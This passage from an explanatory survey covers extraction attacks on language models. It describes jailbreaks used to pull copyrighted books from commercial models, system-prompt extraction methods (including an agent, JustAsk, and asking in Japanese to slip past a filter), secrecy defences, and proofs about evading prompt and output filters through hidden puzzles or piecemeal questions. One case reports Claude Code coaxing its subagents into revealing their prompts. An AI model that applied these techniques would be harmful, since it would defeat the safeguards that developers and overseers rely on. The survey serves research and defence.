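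Someone who can see token probabilities can calculate q without all these tries. By this measure, the greedy test misses more in larger models and for passages that appear more often in the training data.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values for n and p. A developer might not mind if a common phrase comes out after a few tries, but a credit card number that comes out once in 10,000 tries could still do harm. To apply the definition, the developer has to state how many tries an attacker can make, which the claim that a model "does not reproduce its training data" leaves out.

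### Whole books from an open model

Fifty tokens is only about 38 words, but models can sometimes reproduce much longer passages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied the probability method to books and found that the models had not memorised most of them to any great extent. One exception was *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reproduced nearly all of it from a short piece of the opening.

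A book is hard to extract in one go because even a small chance of error at each token adds up over a hundred thousand tokens. The researchers used *beam search*, which tracks several candidate continuations at once and keeps those that are most probable as a whole. This makes the output less likely to go wrong when a single incorrect token is slightly more probable than the right one. Beam search requires control over how the software picks tokens, and the model in this experiment had no chat training. Customers of a commercial service usually get a chat-trained model and can't use beam search, and filters may check the output for copyrighted text.

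### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried it anyway, on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They used thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States, and proceeded in two stages:

1. They gave the model part of a book's opening, usually from the first sentence or two, and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If the reply contained an unbroken stretch covering at least 60% of the words they had held back, they went on.
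2. They asked the model to continue, over and over, until it refused, announced the end of the book or reached a limit on the number of requests. They gave it no more of the book's text.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the first request unaltered. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Their jailbreak, Best-of-N, randomly changes the spelling, capitalization and word order of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions until one works. This form of repeated sampling needs only black-box access.

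To score the results, they counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. A loose retelling scored nothing. GPT-4.1, for instance, wrote a scene with the characters and events of the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, but in different words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Versions of the request needed | Share of book recovered | Longest stretch | Cost of second stage |
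|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

A more detailed list in the same paper gives slightly lower shares, such as 92.3% for Claude, but the overall pattern is the same. Claude also reproduced over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Claude's run cost so much because each request had to include the text so far. Across 480 requests, the model processed about 29 million input tokens and generated about 118,000.

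Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. Gemini, which produced three quarters of the first *Harry Potter* book, produced none of the fourth in the main experiment. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had been trained. No model got past the first stage with it, as expected if the other results come from memory.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the four companies. They adjusted settings such as reply length separately for each model, and mostly report one run per book. The number of versions needed also varied widely by book. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 for *Harry Potter* but only 5 for *The Great Gatsby*, for which Claude took 6.

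GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers then restarted it at each chapter by giving it the chapter's first sentence, and repeated any request it refused. Sometimes it accepted a request it had refused minutes earlier. They recovered more of the books this way, but had to supply more of the original text. In an early trial on the ChatGPT website, they extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they couldn't reliably do through OpenAI's API. GPT-4.1 may therefore have memorised much more of *Harry Potter* than its 4% score indicates.

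The researchers told all four companies about the procedure in September 2025. When they checked again 90 days later, it still worked on some of the systems.

### What courts make of prompted copies

Extracting a *Harry Potter* book from Claude cost $120, far more than a paperback, so the results matter more as evidence in copyright cases than as a way to get the book. Courts in these cases have to decide whether a model's output is an unlawful copy and whether the model's weights contain one. Companies have an easier defence if extracting the text takes unusual effort.

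The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its evidence included long passages from its articles that GPT-4 had reproduced when given their openings. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI complained that the Times had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use, had needed tens of thousands of attempts, and had got results that no normal user would see. The Times replied that it had simply used OpenAI's product to look for evidence of copying. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues still listed the case among those that raise the question of whether memorised text counts as a copy.

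Both sides have a point, but about different questions. The number of attempts helps indicate how often ordinary customers will see copied articles, but it doesn't explain where the text came from. The opening of an article doesn't contain the rest, so a model without web access that continues it exactly for several hundred words must have stored those words, however the request was phrased. Gemini and Grok complied with the first plain request, which weakens the claim that copying takes great effort, although asking a model to continue a book word for word is hardly typical use.

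GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced well-known German song lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from their training data as a whole and do not store particular songs, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich largely sided with GEMA. It held that both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their study.

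American judges have so far been more favourable to the companies. In two decisions from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, they found that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the authors had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output their books. Ahmed and colleagues have since shown how to produce such evidence, but an author would need it for their own book, because the amount that can be extracted varies widely between books. The researchers extracted 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 0.1% of *Catch-22*.

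## 2022–2026: Hidden instructions recovered by asking

A system prompt should be easier to extract than a memorised book. A model has to reproduce a book from its weights, but the whole system prompt is in its context, and language models are very good at copying from their context. An extracted prompt is harder to verify, though. Anyone can compare an extracted chapter of *Harry Potter* with a printed copy, but someone who gets what looks like a company's secret instructions usually has nothing to compare them with, and a model can easily invent plausible ones.

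### How instructions became secrets

After GPT-3, many companies built products by writing instructions, called a prompt, for a model that anyone could pay to use. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) point out in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that the prompt is often the most valuable part of such a product, since a competitor who has it can copy most of what the product does. People also sold prompts on online marketplaces.

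Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro named this kind of extraction *prompt leaking* in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022). They distinguished it from *goal hijacking*, where a user's text makes the model abandon its task for another. Both attacks worked on GPT-3 with short handwritten inputs. GPT-3 received the developer's instructions and the user's text as one document, so either could change the task.

The first famous case came in February 2023, days after Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine Bing. Users got Bing Chat to print its instructions, which included the code name Sydney and an order not to disclose it. Microsoft confirmed to *The Verge* that the rules were genuine.

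By 2026 volunteers had published large collections of such prompts. One belongs to Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who describes himself as a random guy from Iceland whose hobby is playing with AI. billionsnetwork's *The instructions behind the machine* covers about 250 files from his collection. They come from twelve AI companies, and the longest is 200 times the length of the shortest. The collection also featured in a May 2026 *Washington Post* article, which RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) describes. A Greek account of the same story, in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, gives lengths of 2,300 to 27,000 words for the prompts of the chatbots Johnson had questioned.

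Many of the rules are mundane. Claude must never reproduce song lyrics, and OpenAI's programming tool Codex must not mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added this rule after users noticed that ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. Editing a system prompt is much faster and cheaper than retraining the model.

### Comparing the replies

Most of these files have no official version to check against. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a method that also estimates whether a recovered prompt is real. They tested it on 853 prompts that they had put in place themselves, so they could check every guess. The method has three steps:

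1. Send the service up to 105 different requests for its instructions, each in a new conversation. The researchers wrote five of these and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more.
2. Compare each reply with the others. If the model is copying a real prompt, the replies should agree closely, while invented prompts are likely to differ. The researchers trained a small language model on 16,000 replies to known prompts to estimate how much of the true prompt a reply contains, given what the other replies say.
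3. Pick the reply with the highest estimate. The estimate also serves as a measure of confidence in the guess.

This cost less than a dollar per prompt with GPT-4. The researchers scored the guesses in two ways. The strict score required every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word, and the looser one required at least 90% of its tokens to appear in the right order. These are the averages over three sets of prompts for five of the eleven models:

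| Model | Every sentence recovered | At least 90% of tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| Vicuna 1.3 33B | 69.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |

When the confidence estimate was at least 90%, the guess was correct more than 90% of the time for every model discussed except Alpaca, where the figure was 80%. An attacker who gets a high estimate can therefore be fairly sure the guess is correct without seeing the real prompt.

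The chat templates of Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mark off the system prompt but did little to protect it. The researchers had not told any of the models to keep the prompts secret, so the figures in the table apply only to prompts without that instruction.

Hidden instructions were harder to extract from real services. Bing Chat was instructed not to discuss its rules, and the researchers' request failed in English. It worked when they asked for the answer in Japanese, probably because a filter was checking for the original English text. They then translated the reply back into English.

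The researchers could check one commercial prompt because an Anthropic employee had posted the system prompt of Claude 3. The version they extracted about nine days later was mostly the same, but it lacked three sentences and included a new one about not being able to open links. Requests in several languages produced the same differences, so the researchers suspected that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. This is plausible, though Claude could also have omitted the same three sentences every time. The new sentence is better evidence of a change, because Claude is unlikely to have invented it in every language.

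### Working backwards from ordinary answers

A second method is to collect a model's answers to ordinary questions and try to infer the system prompt from them, since the prompt affects those answers. The model doesn't have to repeat any of its instructions. One way to do this is to train a program on many prompts paired with the outputs they led to, then give it outputs from a service whose prompt is secret.

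In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of this kind. output2prompt uses a trained program and the answers to a fixed set of questions. PRSA sorts services into types and tries to match the style, tone and wording of their answers. T-GPS drafts a prompt and repeatedly revises it using written feedback from a language model.

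The researchers tested T-GPS, PRSA and output2prompt on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts. They extracted keywords from each prompt, such as the names of its tools and the rules it sets, and measured the share each method recovered. T-GPS recovered 10.4% on average, PRSA 4.8% and output2prompt 0.3%. Simply asking for the prompt recovered 16.5%.

These scores are low partly because an answer reveals a rule only if the question triggers it. For example, one test prompt told a warehouse chatbot to check expected demand whenever an item fell below ten units. A customer who asks about an item with 500 in stock will see no sign of this rule. T-GPS recovered the chatbot's general tasks, managing inventory and predicting sales, but not this procedure.

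An instruction to keep the prompt secret is less effective against working backwards from the model's answers, because the questions don't ask for the prompt. In a separate test, such an instruction cut keyword recovery from 13.4% to 2.7% for direct requests and from 19.8% to 12.8% for T-GPS, while PRSA and output2prompt did slightly better with the instruction. Working backwards gives a rough description of the prompt, and forbidding the model to reveal its instructions may not prevent this.

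### An agent that questions other models

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated asking models for their hidden instructions. Their system, JustAsk, is an *agent*, a language model that plans and carries out a series of actions by itself. The idea came from an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which printed its system prompt when the researchers asked for it. The smaller agents that Claude Code manages refused at first, but after the researchers told Claude Code to try an extraction strategy, it persuaded them to reveal their prompts.

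JustAsk has 28 strategies, which the researchers wrote in advance. Fourteen use a single message, for example by claiming to be a developer or asking the model to reflect on its values. The other fourteen spread the request over several messages, such as starting with a small question and gradually asking for more. JustAsk doesn't invent new strategies. It learns which of the existing ones to use on each model, by giving every strategy a score and choosing the highest:

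score = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times JustAsk has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. This is the *upper-confidence-bound rule*. The second term gives a bonus to strategies with few attempts, whose success rates are still uncertain.

Suppose JustAsk has made ten attempts. Strategy A has worked three times out of four, so its score is 0.75 + 1.07 = 1.82. Strategy B has failed on its only attempt, so its score is 0 + 2.15 = 2.15. JustAsk therefore tries B again. If B fails a second time, its score drops to 1.55 and A's rises to 1.84, so JustAsk goes back to A.

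The researchers allowed 20 attempts on each of 41 models and reported success on all of them. Extraction took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation for the 12 closed models, 2.4 for the 23 open models, and 1.3 for the six community fine-tunes (open models that hobbyists or small companies had trained further).

The selection rule probably contributed little to this result. About 85% of the models counted as successes on the first attempt, which left the rule nothing to learn from. Twenty attempts are also too few to try each of the 28 strategies once. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, where the researchers knew the prompt, a plain request scored 0.80 for similarity to the original. JustAsk scored 0.76 after three attempts and 0.89 after ten, so the rule helped only with more attempts.

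### When agreement is not proof

The claim of success on all 41 models depends on how Zheng and colleagues defined success. They converted each reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and scored how similar pairs of replies were. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. They compared replies to the same strategy and replies to different strategies, and counted an average score of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction.

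All 41 models passed, but the lowest score was only 0.715. With a threshold of 0.80, 73.2% of the models would have passed, and with 0.85, only 46.3%. According to a note on the full results, the researchers recorded agreement within a strategy for only two models, but the results list a figure for all 41.

The main problem is that replies can agree without describing a system prompt, and a stricter threshold would not fix this. The paper gives an example of two replies with a similarity of 0.891. Both say the model is an AI assistant made by a certain company, that it tries to be helpful and honest, and that it declines harmful requests. Developers train most assistants to describe themselves this way, so a model could easily give both replies without a system prompt.

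Zhang and colleagues also relied on agreement, but looked for matching text and tested their estimate on thousands of replies to known prompts. Two long replies are far more likely to share a general meaning by chance than to share exact wording. Only one of JustAsk's 41 extractions, from xAI's Grok, contained the wording of an actual prompt. According to Zheng and colleagues, 68% contained only the model's basic identity and generic guidelines.

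Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the strategy. A company is unlikely to write in its system prompt that a competitor made its model, so the wrong answers more likely came from training on text generated by other companies' models.

It is also unclear whether most of these models had a hidden prompt to reveal. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' APIs. API customers normally write the system prompt themselves, and the long instructions used on a company's own chat website don't necessarily apply. Some services may still add their own instructions, but the paper doesn't establish which of the 41 did.

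On the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document to quote. The researchers recorded this as a partial success and kept asking until it gave a fuller description. If the request included no system prompt, the denial was true, and the fuller description came from Claude's training.

A simple control could have tested this by using the same strategies to question an open model with an empty system prompt, but the paper reports no such test. If the model's replies still scored above 0.7, the score could not be used to distinguish an extracted prompt from a self-description. The paper reports a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the true prompt, but this comes from experiments where a prompt was present, so it is not evidence about a model without one.

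### Known prompts and two defences

The evidence is better where someone could compare JustAsk's output with the original prompt. xAI had published Grok's prompt, and other people had recovered Claude Code's from the program's files. Two more programming tools, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have their prompts in their source code.

| System | Source of the true prompt | Similarity |
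|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one of its smaller agents | Program files | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | Source code | 0.67 |

JustAsk recovered real instructions from at least some of these systems. For Claude Code, it found a ban on creating, changing or deleting files that also appears in the program's own copy of its instructions.

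Zheng and colleagues also used known prompts to test two defences on four models. The plain defence asked the model not to share its configuration. The attack-aware defence was about 2,500 characters long, listed the kinds of strategy JustAsk uses, and told the model to refuse when it noticed one.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Attack-aware instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
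| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the plain instruction cut similarity by 6.0% and the attack-aware one by 18.4%. These percentages don't measure how much of the prompt stayed secret, because even a bad guess scores well above zero. If a generic description of an AI assistant scored 0.5, for example, the text extracted without a defence would score only 0.219 higher. The plain instruction would remove about 20% of that advantage, and the attack-aware one about 60%.

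The researchers don't report what a generic guess would score, but it may be fairly high. They based the test prompts on the descriptions they had extracted earlier, which were mostly generic, so a model could produce something similar to the test prompt just by describing itself. The experiment is better evidence for the ranking of the two defences than for the exact percentages.

### Whether a recovered prompt is useful

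Li and colleagues also asked what an attacker can do with a recovered prompt. They argue that common measures of similarity between a recovered prompt and the original can be misleading. In one example, the original prompt says that an agent should access a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A false version that orders the agent to refuse all of this scores 84 out of 100 on a standard measure of shared wording, while a correct version in a different format scores 27.

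They also looked at agents that operate phones, websites and computers. These are harder targets because their prompts are long and users may see only the agents' actions. The researchers' own method, ExtraHerO, starts with a template of the sections a system prompt usually has. It sends questions about one section at a time, compares each reply with the template and writes the next question to fill in what is missing. If the replies stop adding anything new, it moves on, and if they look invented, it starts again from a different angle. The researchers displayed the questions on a web page, where the agents read them from the screen and typed their answers.

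On GPT-4o as a chatbot, ExtraHerO recovered 30.9% of the keywords, compared with 20.0% for the best earlier method. Its results on six agents ranged from 76.9% for MobileAgent, which operates a phone, to 4.0% for SeeAct, a web agent. Yet the text recovered from SeeAct was 78% similar to the original. Recovered text can therefore score high on similarity while missing almost all the specific instructions, which is another reason to doubt claims of success based on similarity alone.

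The choice of measure also affects how well a secrecy instruction seems to work. When Li and colleagues added one, ExtraHerO's similarity score fell only from 81% to 73%, but its keyword recovery fell from 49.9% to 14.6%. The instruction therefore protected much more of the detail than the similarity score suggests. However, the researchers had not adapted any of the attacks to the defence, and Evertz and colleagues' e-mail experiment showed that such protection can disappear quickly once an attacker revises the request.

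To test whether a recovered prompt helps with further attacks, Li and colleagues tried to make the chatbot print a harmless phrase against its instructions. This worked 13.3% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.7% with one from ExtraHerO.

Much of this increase may come from the wording of the attack, which the researchers also changed. The attack without a recovered prompt told the model to ignore its instructions, while the other presented the phrase as a way to acknowledge the text that followed. Prompts from output2prompt, which contained almost none of the right keywords, still raised the success rate to 40.7%. Comparing 40.7% with 76.7% is fairer because both attacks used the same wording. The difference suggests that an accurate prompt helps, and a test with a deliberately wrong prompt would show how much.

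Reading a system prompt might help someone get around its rules, because system prompts often say when the model may make an exception. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers sensitive questions in detail once the conversation has an educational purpose. Someone who reads this rule knows to present the request as educational.

### Why some developers publish

If users can extract a prompt anyway, a company loses little by publishing it. xAI posts Grok's system prompts online, so outsiders have accurate copies to study, at least until the company changes the prompts.

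Publication also lets users see what a company has told the model to do. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a study of users' views on system prompts, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note that these instructions take precedence over what users write. A small change to them can have large effects. In July 2025, after Grok produced antisemitic posts, xAI removed an instruction telling it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Without access to the prompt, users would have had trouble telling whether such behaviour came from the instructions or from training.

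Much of the content of hidden prompts isn't sensitive. For example, Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Claude's prompt about a temporary suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. The prompt includes the notice because the events happened after Claude's training data ended. A small company that has built its whole product around a prompt has more reason to keep it private.

The two largest developers of closed chat models let their models withhold system prompts, within limits. OpenAI's Model Spec treats system and developer messages as confidential by default, but says the model should not lie about them. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline to share a system prompt, but sets a strong rule against deception. A model that follows these documents can refuse to show its instructions but should not pretend that it has none. This makes Claude Opus 4.5's denial to Zheng and colleagues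 somewhat more believable, though training doesn't guarantee that a model follows the rule. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, advises developers not to rely on the secrecy of system prompts at all.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway

It is still unsettled whether the law protects a prompt that a chatbot will reveal. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, an American company that makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in a federal court in Massachusetts. In its complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) accused them of using stolen credentials to enter its service and running dozens of prompt injection attacks to obtain its trade secrets. These included the system prompt, which OpenEvidence considered one of its "crown jewels", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

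Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025, arguing that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret and that the computer-fraud law did not apply to a public website. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, Pathway also said that its app was older than OpenEvidence's product and accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretences.

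A trade secret has legal protection only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes an unrelated case from January 2026 in which a plaintiff lost because she had developed her ideas in a public AI tool. A defendant in a prompt-extraction case could similarly argue that a company has not taken reasonable steps if it puts its secret into a public chatbot and protects it only with an instruction. The company could answer that it restricted access and that its terms of use prohibited extraction. This answer is stronger if the defendant gained access with somebody else's credentials.

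The court never decided between these arguments. Doximity, another competitor that OpenEvidence had sued in June 2025, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 and planned to pursue the allegations in its suit against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). By early 2026, OpenEvidence had dropped its trade-secret claims against Doximity as well. Judge Richard Stearns allowed its claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to continue, along with Doximity's counterclaims for defamation and false advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*.

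On October 15, 2026, OpenEvidence and Doximity told the court that they had agreed to settle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). The next day they asked it to dismiss all the claims permanently (何, 2026, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*). Doximity had denied the allegations. The case settled without a ruling on whether getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt can be trade secret theft.

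## 2023–2026: Mathematical arguments that suppressed information stays reachable

The extraction methods described so far worked on particular models, so better training or filters might eventually stop them. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to prove that some prompts will always get past such defenses. Their theorems rest on assumptions about the model, the filter or the user, and some of these assumptions fit real chatbots poorly.

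### A small part of the model that misbehaves

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly in some particular way, such as insulting people. The mixture reflects the training data. A model learns from many sources, some polite and some not, so its output resembles text from a source picked at random. Later training can make the bad component very unlikely without removing it.

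A prompt changes the odds between the two components. If a sentence is more typical of the bad component, it is evidence that the whole text comes from there, and the model continues accordingly. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the sentence = odds before × (probability of the sentence under the bad component / its probability under the good one)

Suppose the odds of the bad component start at 1 to 1,000,000, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under that component as under the rest of the model. After one sentence the odds are 1 to 100,000, after six they are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1. GPT-3's early users relied on the same effect when they wrote the opening of the document they wanted and let the model continue it.

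The main theorem gives a number of sentences that is enough to make the model behave almost as badly as its bad component:

n = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

α is the bad component's initial share, and β is the minimum amount, on average, that each of its sentences adds to the logarithm of the odds. ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad component's, with behaviour scored from −1 to 1. If α is one in a million, each sentence multiplies the odds by ten (β = ln 10) and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 8.6, so nine sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only three more sentences.

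Common protections also increase the amount of text the user needs, but they don't prevent the result. A system prompt in the style of the good component lowers the odds before the user writes anything, so the user needs extra text roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals also lower the odds because they become part of the context. If the developer generates 1,000 replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the user in the example needs three more sentences.

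It is less clear that real models are mixtures of this kind. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem also requires the bad part to stay bad after every possible prompt, and every further sentence to keep separating the two parts. Nobody knows how to extract such a component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model that they had trained to be disagreeable. When they prompted the original model with sentences written by the copy, it behaved much like the copy after about three sentences. A default protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

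This fits the theory, but it would also happen if the model simply imitates the text in its context. The theorem does not cover filters or methods that change the model's internal states while it runs.

The mixture view of secrets is most convincing when training has suppressed an answer that the model still sometimes gives. Qwen3, for example, occasionally answers truthfully about Xinjiang, as it would if the mixture had a small truthful component. If neither the weights nor the context contains the secret, any answer that seems to reveal it can only be a guess.

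### Prompts that exist and prompts that someone can find

A proof that some prompt reveals a secret may be useless to an attacker. A chat model will print almost any password if the prompt includes that password and asks the model to repeat it. As with memorised text, a prompt counts as extraction only if someone could write it without already knowing the secret.

Wolf and colleagues proved that such prompts exist and also gave a method for writing them, which is to sample sentences from the bad component. This is practical for general bad behaviour, since anyone can train an open model to produce rude text and copy its output. It may not be practical for extracting a secret. If the bad component is the part of the model that outputs the password, its typical sentences contain the password, so an asker who doesn't know it can't write them. But if the bad component is the part that generates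 open discussion of the model's instructions, an asker can imitate the style without knowing what the instructions are.

Blind search is hopeless as a general method because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens. But people rarely search blindly, and JustAsk usually succeeded on the first attempt, by its own measure. Existence proofs don't show how hard a prompt is to find, which depends on the model and the secret.

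### Prompts that look innocent to a filter

A developer who can't make a model safe may instead filter the prompts it receives. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work. Their construction uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a problem that one person can set quickly but others can solve only by doing a long calculation one step at a time.

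The puzzle uses a number n that is the product of two primes. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows the factors of 77 can skip most of this. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Because 77 = 7 × 11, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a shortcut that works without the factors.

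The attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, and then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt. To do this, the attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing each word partly at random, and replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. These look just as random, so the resulting text looks like any other innocent prompt. The model works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

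The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve, which most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. A bigger limitation is that Ball and colleagues build the model specifically for the proof, with the decoding procedure inside it. They show that for some models, every fast prompt filter fails, and they admit that their own model behaves in a contrived way. Their broader conclusion that outside filters can't make AI safe goes further than the proof. The result does rule out a general guarantee that a fast filter will work regardless of the model.

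In another version, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and even a filter with far more computing time fails. This is also an extreme case of a working prompt that outsiders can't find. Anyone with the key can write one in moments, but a tester without it could find one only by chance. Even years of failed attempts therefore couldn't show whether the model had such a trigger.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's output, but there the harm lies in a message that takes impractically long to decode. This setup makes sense if the harm comes from carrying out a plan whose effects nobody can foresee. The result matters much less for secrets, because readers learn nothing from a leak they cannot decode.

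### Harmless answers that add up

Users can also try to get past an output filter by asking for the answer in code. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that tries to block every text from which the user could recover something forbidden. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user has. For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, so any permitted text might be an encoded version of a forbidden one. To be certain of blocking everything forbidden, the filter would have to block every output.

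This result concerns certainty in the worst case. The strict proof doesn't cover filters that also read the prompt, and these may notice the instructions for the code. Models also make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, although they can avoid many of these mistakes by running a program.

A second argument in *LLM Censorship* is that an asker can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, without having to fool the filter about any single output. In the extreme case, the filter allows only the replies "yes" and "no". Computers can store each character of a password as seven binary digits, so the asker can still recover a twenty-character password with 140 questions, each of which reveals only one digit.

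The asker has to know how to combine the pieces, and for some secrets this is most of the difficulty. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that prints letters of the alphabet does not thereby reveal every sentence those letters could spell. The password attack works because the asker knows the order of the digits in advance and the model answers questions about the digits.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how well answers to harmless-looking questions can be combined to answer a harmful one. They used multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that the safety filter Llama Guard 3 had flagged. A small model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, asked a larger model behind the filter about them, and used the answers to choose an option. For comparison, the same small model tried to jailbreak the larger one with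 PAIR, a method that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works.

The score depends on how much the small model's confidence in the correct option rises:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Because of the factor in front, the score depends on the final confidence as well as the relative increase. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores a hundred times as much.

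| Method and small model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless parts, Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Harmless parts, Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Jailbreak, Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Jailbreak, Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Asking for the information in parts leaked more and triggered the filter less often, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could be due to chance. Each attack took about six exchanges. The targets were exam questions with a short list of possible answers, so a little background knowledge could help a lot in identifying the right one. It would be impossible to recover a random password from general background answers.

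*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* also describes a defence with a guarantee. The system passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing, where

t = permitted leakage per question / largest leakage any question could cause

If the answers depend on each other only through the secret, the leakage from k questions is at most k times the amount permitted per question. Suppose a developer wants to allow 1 bit in total over 100 questions, or 0.01 bit each, and the worst question could leak 0.5 bit. Then t is 0.02, and the system answers one question in fifty. Honest users get the same treatment wherever the defence applies, so their benefit falls to a fiftieth. To use the defence, the developer would have to know the worst possible leakage over all questions and all askers, and nobody can calculate that for a real model.

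### Bits per question

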